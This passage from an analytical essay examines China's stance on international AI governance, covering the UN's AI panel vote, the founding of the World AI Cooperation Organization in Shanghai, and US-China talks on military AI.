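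The usual Chinese argument for the UN is that it lets every country take part. A panellist made this argument in June 2025 at a session that China's internet regulator hosted at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Norway. Wu's university and the Internet Society of China helped organise the session, though Wu was not a listed speaker. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Building an International AI Cooperation Ecosystem* (2025), the panellist said that AI is a global problem that needs every country's participation, and that only the UN offers this. The UN does bring countries together, but it is difficult for 193 of them to agree on anything demanding, which may be why the UN's work on AI so far consists of a research panel, a meeting and resolutions.

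The American position changed under Trump. The day before the Dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. European governments and China voted in favour.

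This vote on the UN panel is the clearest evidence on whether the West opposes UN-centred governance. The United States was almost alone, and most of the West sided with China. Ma Xinmin, the Foreign Ministry's legal adviser, has described the field in terms of "four battles" between West and East, according to Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*. That description may suit some disputes, such as those over human rights, but it does not fit this vote.

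### A new organisation in Shanghai

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement that founded WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July. The founders included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no Western country, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. The article describes the organisation as an attempt to build a parallel structure outside Western influence. On 17 July Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

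The Initiative had supported talks within the UN framework on a new institution, but in July 2025 China itself proposed WAICO, a separate body to be based in Shanghai. It is not obvious why a government that wants AI governed through the UN would do this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the proposal as a way to practise multilateralism, which is a looser idea than working through the UN because any group of cooperating states can claim to practise it.

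Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who served on the UN's AI advisory body, offers a better defence in CGTN's *Expert* (2025). Zeng said no single platform can solve every problem, and the UN's job is to inspire other organisations and coordinate their efforts. WAICO could fit this arrangement if it mostly provides training and computing power, which the UN has little money for. UN officials do not seem to regard it as a rival. A speaker in Shanghai, whose speech the United Nations transcribed, thanked Xi and called the organisation the "natural development" of the Initiative.

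But this defence weakens China's wider argument. If 29 states, about 15% of the UN's members, may found an AI organisation and invite others to join later, then so may the governments that met at Bletchley or the European states that wrote a treaty on AI. Chinese critics would have to object to what such groups do, not just to their small size. WAICO would be easier to defend than a Western rule-making group as long as it only helps its members. Once it writes technical standards that companies in non-member countries must meet to sell their products, it will face the complaint that Ma Jihua made about Western rules in 2023.

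### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China has also been willing to discuss the most dangerous uses of AI with the United States alone. At the 2024 Geneva talks, its delegation argued that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and protested against American restrictions. US officials had said beforehand that they expected no concrete agreements, and none followed directly. That November, though, Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was close to the joint commitment Brian Tse had suggested a year earlier, but it only affirmed a principle.

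The phrase "main channel" does not rule out such talks, and the two countries with the most powerful AI have good reason to speak directly about accidents and weapons. The talks fit less well with Ma Zhaoxu's demand at the UN for "equal decision-making", because the other 191 members have no part in them.
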